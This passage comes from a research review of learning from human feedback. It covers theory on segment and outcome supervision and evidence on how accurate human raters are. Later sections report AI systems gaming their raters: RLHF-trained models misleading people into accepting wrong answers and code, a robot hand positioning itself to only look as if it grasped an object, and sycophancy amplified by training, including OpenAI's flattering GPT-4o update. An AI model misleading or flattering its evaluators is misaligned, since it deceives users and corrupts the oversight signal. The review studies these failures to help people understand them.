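| 10 | 1 | 0.197 | 73.1% → 50.0% | 1.6 |

The mistake adds about eight thumbs-down labels per 100,000 runs when each run gets a single label, but 15 per 100 on the segment where it happened when each run is split into five separately labeled segments.

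Adding segments helps only up to a point. The lower bound also contains a factor of √m, and beyond about H·r_max segments (ten in this example), √m grows faster than the exponential shrinks. Very short segments carry so little reward that their labels are nearly random.

By contrast, Du and colleagues proved that with sum feedback, the number of segments doesn't affect the best achievable regret, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner needs a good estimate of the total reward that a policy earns, and splitting the run doesn't make that estimate more precise. If each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10. If the run is split into ten equal segments, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but the noise in their sum still has a standard deviation of 10.

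Their simulations matched both results. Each run had 100 steps and between 1 and 100 segments, with r_max set to 0.5. With binary labels, regret rose very steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. With sums, regret stayed almost level and fell slightly when there were many segments. A program generated the labels from the formulas that the theorems assume, so the simulations test the mathematics and not how people rate.

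The results for binary feedback apply to labels on a single run, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up. A pairwise comparison avoids part of the problem because it depends only on the difference between two totals. Runs with totals of 10 and 9 would both get a thumbs-up almost every time, but the better one would still win 73% of comparisons. The problem remains when one run is far better than the other, because the rater's choice is then almost certain and provides little information about any particular step.

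Du's model needs a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impossible in large environments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the work to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner can use experience in one state to learn about another. They found the same contrast between binary feedback, where the exponential factor remains, and sum feedback, where regret grows as d·√(HK) regardless of the number of segments. They also let the learner choose where to cut each run and found that, under the standard method of analysis, segments of equal length gave the best bound. The analysis assumes that raters judge every kind of segment equally well, but people may find a complete sentence or driving manoeuvre easier to judge than a piece of the same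 length that stops halfway through one.

### Whether the learner needs step-level labels

Researchers on reasoning call one label per run *outcome supervision* and a label for each step *process supervision*. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) presents a central theorem suggesting that outcome supervision is often enough in principle. The learner starts with a fixed set of runs and their total rewards. It uses half of the runs to fit a reward for each step by least squares, fills in the missing step rewards for the other half, and then applies any method designed for step rewards. The extra error grows only polynomially with the length of the run. The paper extends the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons and direct preference optimization. It also suggests that if step labels work better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in current algorithms.

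The theorem requires *coverage*, meaning that the data must contain the steps a good policy would take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the good policy takes an action in a given state and how often the data contains it. Suppose a task has ten independent yes-or-no choices, the data contains random choices, and the best policy always chooses yes. The ratio is 2 for each choice and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the complete sequence. The theorem depends only on the single-step ratio, which makes it much stronger than an analysis based on complete sequences.

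Much of this advantage disappears for text. When the state includes every earlier token, the model can reach a state only by writing that exact text, so the ratio for the last token equals the ratio for the whole response. The theorem still holds, but the error it allows can grow exponentially with response length. The bound stays useful if the policy remains close to the model that generated the data, or if a few features capture what matters about the text so far.

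*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. Under a similar coverage condition, outcome feedback required only about H times as many runs as step feedback. But credit assignment can be hard even when runs are short. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner given step rewards can find a good policy in about d² runs, while one given only outcome rewards needs a number of runs exponential in d.

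Chen and colleagues warn that a learner can get stuck if it fits a reward model first and then optimises against it, as the usual RLHF pipeline does. In the worst case, it keeps collecting runs that never expose the reward model's errors, so no amount of further data helps. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the value estimates together.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two kinds of supervision on a fixed dataset of runs, each H steps long. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs if each has only a total reward, compared with H³/ε² if every step has its own reward. Ignoring constants, that is a hundredfold difference for runs of 100 steps. However, each run with step rewards has H labels, so outcome supervision needs more runs but the same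 order of labels, H⁴/ε². Extra runs are quick to collect when a chatbot writes short answers, but slow when a robot or an agent works for hours.

Ren and Xie's gap seems to conflict with Du's finding that finer sums hardly help, at least partly because the two analyses assume different amounts of noise. In Du's model, each step adds independent noise, so the typical error in the total grows as √H. Ren and Xie allow any total that is right on average, even if its error is as large as H. Separate step rewards help more when the totals are less accurate.

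All these bounds for totals assume that a run's value is the sum of its steps' values. Ren and Xie also analysed tasks that succeed only if every step is correct, such as a proof. A learner may then need on the order of 2^H runs, or about a million for 20 steps. In their worst case, almost no run in the data succeeds, and a run with 19 correct steps gets the same score of 0 as a run with none.

Emadi reached a similar conclusion using information theory. If good and bad early steps can lead to the same later situations, each further step makes it harder to tell from the outcome which kind of early step was taken. The information that the final outcome carries about step t shrinks as η^(H−t), where η is the share that remains after each step. If η is 0.85, less than 1% remains after 30 steps. Sampling more responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, helps only up to a point, because the responses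 resemble each other. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides at most about as much information as ten independent ones. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, because the coverage ratio Jia and colleagues use grows exponentially with the length of the run in Emadi's setting.

### Assumptions that fail with people

The assumption that rewards add up is the first to fail. If each step of a 100-step argument has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected total is 99 out of 100, but as Emadi points out, the chance that the whole argument is valid is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A learner that maximises the sum will therefore accept arguments that are mostly correct but invalid. Coverage and repetition don't add up sentence by sentence either, and there is evidence that people don't judge a run by summing its moments.

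The theorems also assume that labels are right on average. The ten raters who all missed the false sentence in answer A break that assumption, and least squares would recover step rewards that fit their mistaken totals. Shorter segments would help only if they led raters to check more carefully. The theory doesn't show whether they would, because it assumes the same kind of rater at every segment length. Asking for more labels may even make them worse. Efroni and colleagues warn that users may lose patience and become more negative about a product when they have to score more of its steps.

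Du's exponential factor also depends on the assumption that a rater becomes more certain as a good run gets longer. A person might instead judge the average quality of a run. In the example with 20 steps, a perfect run would then average 0.5, and one bad action would lower the average to 0.45. The chance of a thumbs-up would fall by about one percentage point, from 62% to 61%. That signal is still weak, but more than a hundred times stronger than the one in the first row of the table. For raters like this, the number of labels needed when labelling only whole runs would grow polynomially with length, and dividing runs into segments would help much less than the theorem implies.

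## How closely raters agree on whole responses

Two people who compare the same pair of responses usually agree on which is better 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The rate depends on how similar the responses are, what the raters have to judge, and whether they can declare a tie.

### Measured agreement

In OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, the hired raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. They were about as consistent as the researchers who wrote their instructions. On summaries from one small model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

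Agreement varied widely around those averages. The least skilled raters matched the researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy. The most skilled raters matched them on about 85% of the easiest pairs, in which a person had written one summary and a weaker model the other. RLHF produces many hard pairs because it usually samples both responses from one policy. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of pairs when they worked alone, and on about 95% when they discussed the pairs.

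Early chatbot projects found similar or lower agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group of raters did so about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on the company's 2022 assistant.

When raters are allowed to call a tie, they disagree mostly about ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one rater, who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. The remaining five agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with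 an average kappa of 0.68. Forcing raters to choose probably turns some of those ties into near-random labels.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56% of pairs, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 comparisons using a protocol that specified four axes of comparison. Pairwise kappa was 0.67 to 0.77, and all three gave the same label to 70 items. The paper concludes that such comparisons are objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste. Agreement alone can't establish this, because a precise protocol can also make people consistently wrong.

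*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each rater's reliability in two public preference datasets. Reliability here is how often a rater gives the label that a statistical model infers to be right. The possible labels are a win for either response or a tie, so guessing would score 0.33. The average was 0.65 for MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and 0.62 for part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs).

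### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that p is about 0.84, so 16% of single labels are wrong. The two raters disagree on 27% of pairs, where one of them is wrong, and both are wrong on another 2.6%. The table shows the formula's results for several of the measured figures, along with the accuracy of a majority vote among three such raters.

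| Agreement of two raters | Accuracy of one | Accuracy of a vote of three | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 75% | Persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| 63% | 75% | 85% | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | InstructGPT's training raters |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | InstructGPT's separate group of raters |
| 85% | 92% | 98% | Easiest summary pairs, most skilled raters |

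The summarisation project allows a rough check on the assumption of independence. With agreement of 72%, p is about 0.83, and a majority vote of three raters is right about 92% of the time. If the researchers were as accurate as a single rater, they should agree with the vote on about 78% of pairs. They agreed with it on 77%, compared with 72% for single labels. The 72% could also have arisen if everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%, but then voting would not have raised agreement, because the majority of several random choices is still random. Many of the disagreements therefore look like slips that a vote can correct.

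This check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. Suppose everybody picks the wrong response on 20% of pairs because it states a falsehood fluently. Agreement on those pairs is 100%, so an overall agreement rate of 73% implies an accuracy of only 79% on the rest, and 63% overall instead of 84%. Shared successes distort the estimate much less. If everybody is right on 20% of pairs because they are easy, the same agreement rate implies an overall accuracy of 83%.

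The formula also has a second solution, because raters who are right 16% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 84% of the time. High agreement shows that raters are responding to something in common, but only evidence beyond the ratings can show whether that something is quality.

The summarisation team came close to such evidence with edited summaries. Some raters made small changes to improve a summary, and other people then compared the two versions. They preferred the edited version 84% of the time, but only 76% when the edit had shortened the summary. The 84% equals the accuracy implied by 73% agreement, but this is probably a coincidence, because the pairs were of a different kind and the "right" answer rested only on the editor's judgment.

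### Scores against comparisons

Researchers often say that people compare responses more reliably than they score them. Scores vary a good deal even when raters have detailed guidance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had 15 Korean speakers score answers to 90 questions about Korea from 1 to 5. Every rater had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer worth 5 points, and had to justify each score. Two raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time, were one point apart 30.7% of the time, and were further apart 17.1% of the time.

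A match rate of 52% with five options isn't necessarily worse than 73% with two. The Korean raters agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best. This is more worrying for training because, as a policy improves, it produces more of the answers that raters agree on least. Some of the large gaps between raters' scores came from carelessness, such as giving several answers the same score after a very brief look.

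In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. They then converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons on 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its detailed results list that figure for the AI judge, GPT-3.5.) The cross-tabulated results give a kappa of only about 0.11.

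Most of the mismatches involve ties. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while on 14% the two formats produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two good responses may both earn a 6 even if the rater would prefer one of them.

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the 59.4% mismatch between scores and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, while random answers with a similar share of ties would get about 55%. Under the same rule, agreement between scores and comparisons is about 63% (40.6% plus half of the 45% where only one side declared a tie), so people's scores predicted comparisons about as well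 as other people's comparisons did. The two figures are only roughly comparable because a majority of three is steadier than a single judgement, but their closeness makes the 59.4% weak evidence that changing the format changes what people prefer.

The feedback format made a clearer difference when people evaluated trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. Human judges then evaluated these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the gains were similar, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

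Some of the support for comparisons comes from AI judges. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge videos of robots, using 1,000 cases with human preference ratings. Their own model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the human judgements, while its scores had a correlation of 0.42. Comparisons also correlated better than scores for every other model they tested. In the training labels they collected from an AI teacher, scores contradicted comparisons on about 20% of pairs. They removed the conflicts by editing the scores to match the comparisons, which improves the scores only if the comparisons are right. The correlations show that models compare better than they score, but the same may not be true of people.

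For human raters, comparisons have two well-supported advantages over ratings. They produce fewer ties (31% against 41% in the work of Bansal and colleagues), and they don't depend on how generous a rater is. But neither advantage makes the choice of winner more accurate. A fair test would have the same people judge the same responses twice in each format, then compare the formats on how consistent the judgments are and how well they predict an independent measure of quality.

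### Human labels that contradict the true reward

Simulated control tasks provide an independent check on human labels, because a program computes the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with this reward for two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other.

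The paper describes the labels as exceptionally noisy. But noise alone is a poor explanation for rates above 50%, because people who guessed on every pair would contradict the reward only about half the time. Chance could still account for the 55%. In 100 guesses, at least 55 would contradict the reward about 18% of the time, and at least 60 would do so only about 3% of the time. In a much larger set, either rate would be evidence of a systematic cause.

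The raters may have used a different standard. The reward for a clip adds up values from every moment, while a person might care mainly about how the clip ends or whether the hand seems in control. The labels could then accurately reflect what people wanted and still contradict the program. A mistake in recording which clip won would also push the figure above 50%. Yang and colleagues don't test these explanations against each other.

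Their training results are also hard to interpret. Two of the three methods they compared scored between 70 and 89 on the pen tasks, although most of the labels contradicted the reward used to calculate those scores. The third method scored 4.5 and 14.4. The high scores might mean that the labels contained useful information, but a policy trained on fixed recordings can also do well with a wrong reward because it stays close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the "survival instinct", and Yang and colleagues chose other tasks for most of their experiments to avoid it. On the pen tasks, their own method also included a term that rewards imitating the recorded behaviour.

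A second group of raters could help show whether the first group made errors or applied a different standard. If both groups were guessing, they would agree with each other on about half of the pairs. If they shared a standard that conflicts with the programmed reward, they would agree with each other much more often while still contradicting the reward.

### Noise or taste

When raters disagree about a chatbot response, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking the same rater twice helps to distinguish these cases, because someone with stable preferences should give the same answer both times.

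*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

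If people repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, two equally inconsistent people with identical tastes would also agree on about 68% of pairs. So agreement of 63% to 73% between raters could arise without any difference in taste. To measure how much tastes differ, researchers would need to know how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. The ChatGPT users each judged answers to their own questions, so researchers can't use their ratings to measure agreement between raters.

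Differences in preference could produce the same agreement rate without any rater error. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, as will two raters who each make mistakes on 16% of pairs. A majority vote improves the labels if the minority is mistaken, but if the minority has different preferences, the vote discards those preferences and makes people seem to agree more than they do.

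Agreement rose to 95% when the summarisation researchers discussed their comparisons, which suggests that many disagreements came from oversights or unclear instructions. Colleagues may also give way to each other, so the rise is an upper estimate of how much disagreement discussion resolves. The persuasion data show that raters' choices can share a common signal even when agreement is very low. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, which would be very unlikely if people had chosen at random. A majority's choice is more stable than the choices of the single raters behind the 56% figure, so the AI's higher figure doesn't mean it judges persuasion better than a person.

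### Weighting raters by reliability

Most training methods count a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one once the majority has fixed the label. Huang and colleagues tried to use the extra information. Their method, which builds on work by Dawid and Skene from 1979, alternates between two estimates. From the current best guess at the right labels, it estimates how often each rater gives each label when a given label is right. From those error rates, it re-estimates the right labels, giving reliable raters more influence, and it repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then drops the pairs it infers to be ties and weights the rest in training:

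weight = ½ · (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

Here H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote in bits, excluding ties, and λ is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters has an entropy of 0.97. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.51, so the unanimous comparison counts about 1.7 times as much.

They tested reliability weighting with three training algorithms, two starting models, both datasets and three measures of performance, for a total of 36 comparisons with ordinary training. It was significantly better in 15 and slightly worse in four. Ten of the 15 gains came with one algorithm, SimPO, which often did badly without the weighting. In one case on HelpSteer2, the weighting raised the trained model's win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the model's win rate was 31.6% before preference training.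 With the other two algorithms, only five of 24 comparisons improved significantly.

The gains seem to come more from choosing better labels than from weighting them. For one model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The rate was 37.5% without the agreement weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates. The method also inferred ties on 29% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% under simple voting, so some of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of the rater's identity. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that knowing who gave each label helps.

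In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation team found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them, since even a noisy label carries some information.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows mathematically that if AI judges err independently, one that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a system that knows the judge's accuracy can reverse its verdicts. In Li's experiments, dropping weak judges sometimes improved raw accuracy, but keeping all the judges usually worked best for producing a well-calibrated probability that a response is better. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the average log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five most accurate judges.

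Li could measure each judge's accuracy because the benchmarks came with correct answers. Ordinary preference data has none, so Huang and colleagues infer each rater's reliability from how the raters' labels agree with one another. This works when errors are independent, but it can fail when most raters share a mistake. If nine raters repeatedly miss false sentences like the one in answer A and a tenth catches them, the method will tend to rate the tenth as unreliable. It will tend to do the same to a rater whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's.

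## Why an overall rating is hard to give accurately

To give answer A or B an overall rating, a rater has to read all of it, find the faults, check the facts, weigh the faults against one another, and turn the result into a score or a choice. Raters make mistakes at each step, and the rating doesn't show at which step a mistake was made.

### Reading everything

Raters often judge text that they haven't had time to read. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The raters were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they earned $3 for a correct judgement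 and $1.50 for a wrong one. With a model that had not yet gone through RLHF, they were still wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Three minutes is short but not unrealistic. Wen and colleagues note that much crowdsourced feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it. Developers also often pay raters per item, which Casper and colleagues describe as an incentive to cut corners. The time pressure is even greater when raters evaluate long runs by AI agents.

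Extra time doesn't help raters if they can't see the evidence they need. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, based on ratings from people who saw flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on screen. A rater is in a similar position when a chatbot claims to have tested some code but the rater can't see the test results.

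### Finding and checking errors

Raters also miss errors when they can read the whole response. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious or assertive in tone, and others simple or complex in language. Crowdworkers then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it contained a factual error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

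| Style of response | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found one | Reports as a share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found that assertive responses were twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers reported errors in less than a third as many assertive responses as the researchers did. The cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had little effect on reports of factual errors, but it did hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex responses and crowdworkers reported in 3.2%.

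The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that crowdworkers caught, since some of their reports may have been false alarms. The limit is rough because the researchers checked only a sample and don't regard their own labels as strictly unbiased.

Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have looked up much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so at least half must have spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and answer seven questions about each response. The low detection rates therefore apply to hurried checking, and people who took longer might do better.

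Even careful raters might not judge a response accurately. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people had unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical ones. Casper and colleagues therefore treat carelessness as a problem that better methods could reduce, but the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF.

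Majority votes can hide errors that are hard to spot. A vote improves on a single rater only if each rater is right more than half the time, and most raters miss a well-hidden error. Hosking's team collected about four judgements of each response and recorded the most common one, averaging when there was a tie. If each of four raters has a 30% chance of noticing a false claim, this method records the claim as false only about 22% of the time. Counting a response as faulty when at least one of the four reports an error would catch the false claim 76% of the time, but would also cause more false alarms.

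Overall scores also correlate with surface qualities. A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. They also preferred longer responses, until repetition became a problem. Good answers may tend to be confident and thorough, so these correlations don't prove that tone or length misled the raters. The results on factual errors are stronger evidence, because in that case the researchers varied the tone themselves and had an estimate of the true error rate.

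A bad impression can distort judgement too. Hosking and colleagues showed some raters responses that the model had written for different prompts. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradictions. Raters still reported more of both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and let it influence their answers about each criterion. If so, asking about each criterion separately may not produce independent ratings.

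Expert checking may make ratings more accurate. The researchers found errors in nearly five times as many ordinary responses as the crowdworkers did, but they had more time, more knowledge and a stronger motive, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Hosking and colleagues recommend a trained and well-motivated pool of raters, but didn't test one. AI systems could also help, for instance by writing critiques, generating test cases or debating each other. Wen and colleagues list these methods but didn't measure them, and they note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

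### What training does with the errors that raters miss

An error that raters overlook does limited damage if it occurs at random, but training can make it more common if responses containing it tend to score well.

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing models before and after RLHF on the reading task and a programming task. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The raters didn't know which model had produced an output. The table shows how often they judged a wrong output correct, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

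| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while their correctness barely changed. Lower effort by the raters doesn't explain this, because on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official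 tests, but its error was easier to find.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the evidence. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. After fixing them in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The criticism affects the "before" column less, because those outputs came from models that hadn't gone through the faulty training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

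Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how training can enlarge a small bias in raters. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who holds a false belief. If training could maximise the score minus the drift penalty exactly, the result would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores the agreeing response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training would do so 96% of the time afterwards. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a 60–40 preference among raters can clearly turn into something much more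 one-sided.

The bias has to hold on average, and a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time on a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The score difference is 0.405 on each of the nine pairs and −4.6 on the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction overall.

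Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding false beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because the experiment measured only reward models, we can't tell from it how much of the bias came from raters and how much from the way the models generalised.

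Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake, but these explanations are still conjecture. Shapira and colleagues predict that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as happens when chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure to which such clicks may have contributed. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

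The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable responses. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The others included changes to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. The case therefore doesn't show what effect thumbs data would have had alone. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

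Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The experts had noticed something that the ratings did not show, but their impression was too vague to outweigh the positive ratings, and the company released the update. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

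### Weighing unlike faults

Two careful raters who find the same faults in answers A and B can still choose differently, because they may weigh those faults differently. Suppose A contains a false sentence and B leaves half of the question unanswered. A rater who deducts more points for the false sentence will choose B, while one who deducts more for the missing half will choose A.

| | f | c | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
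|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | A |
| Second rater | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | B |

The two raters disagree because nobody gave them values for f and c, so each supplied their own. Neither made a mistake, so more time, more training in fact-checking or an AI assistant that finds every fault would not resolve the disagreement. A reward model trained on their choices learns a compromise between the two sets of weights, and that compromise depends on who did the rating.

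Hosking and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to different errors when nobody tells them what matters. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 outputs, and a different group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. The researchers then used a regression to measure how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's own information lowered it much less.

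The regression can't show whether people care little about truth or fail to notice factual errors. Crowdworkers in the later experiment missed most factual errors, and an error that a rater doesn't notice can't lower the score. Refusals are obvious, and raters agreed on them almost perfectly (0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.64 for factual errors).

The form that raters fill in can change how much weight they give to each kind of error. The crowdworkers who marked errors from a list also gave overall scores, and these scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than the scores of people who had never seen the list. A checklist therefore influences the overall rating that comes after it, which helps if the list covers what matters but does harm if it omits something important.

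Raters given the same written criteria may still score responses differently if they understand the words differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem.

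The usual remedy is a codebook, detailed instructions that define each criterion and set their order of priority. Raters with detailed instructions agreed well when they compared answers on four set axes, but the Korean raters, who had a rubric, reached only mediocre agreement. The two projects involved different tasks and don't show how much the instructions helped. A codebook can get raters to use the same weights, but someone still has to choose them.

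If the task calls for a score, the rater must also place the result on a scale. Casper and colleagues note that people often have no clear way to quantify how successful a response was. A scale with a few named points is easier to use, but averaging the scores can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model always gets a 4, while another gets a 5 half the time and a 2 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But averaging assumes that the points are evenly spaced. If a 5 is worth 10 to users and the other points are worth their face value, the second model is better, with an average value of 6. A pairwise comparison avoids the scale, but raters still have to weigh the faults.

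### Deciding what to look for

Raters often work out their criteria as they rate. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. Most knew little about robotics.

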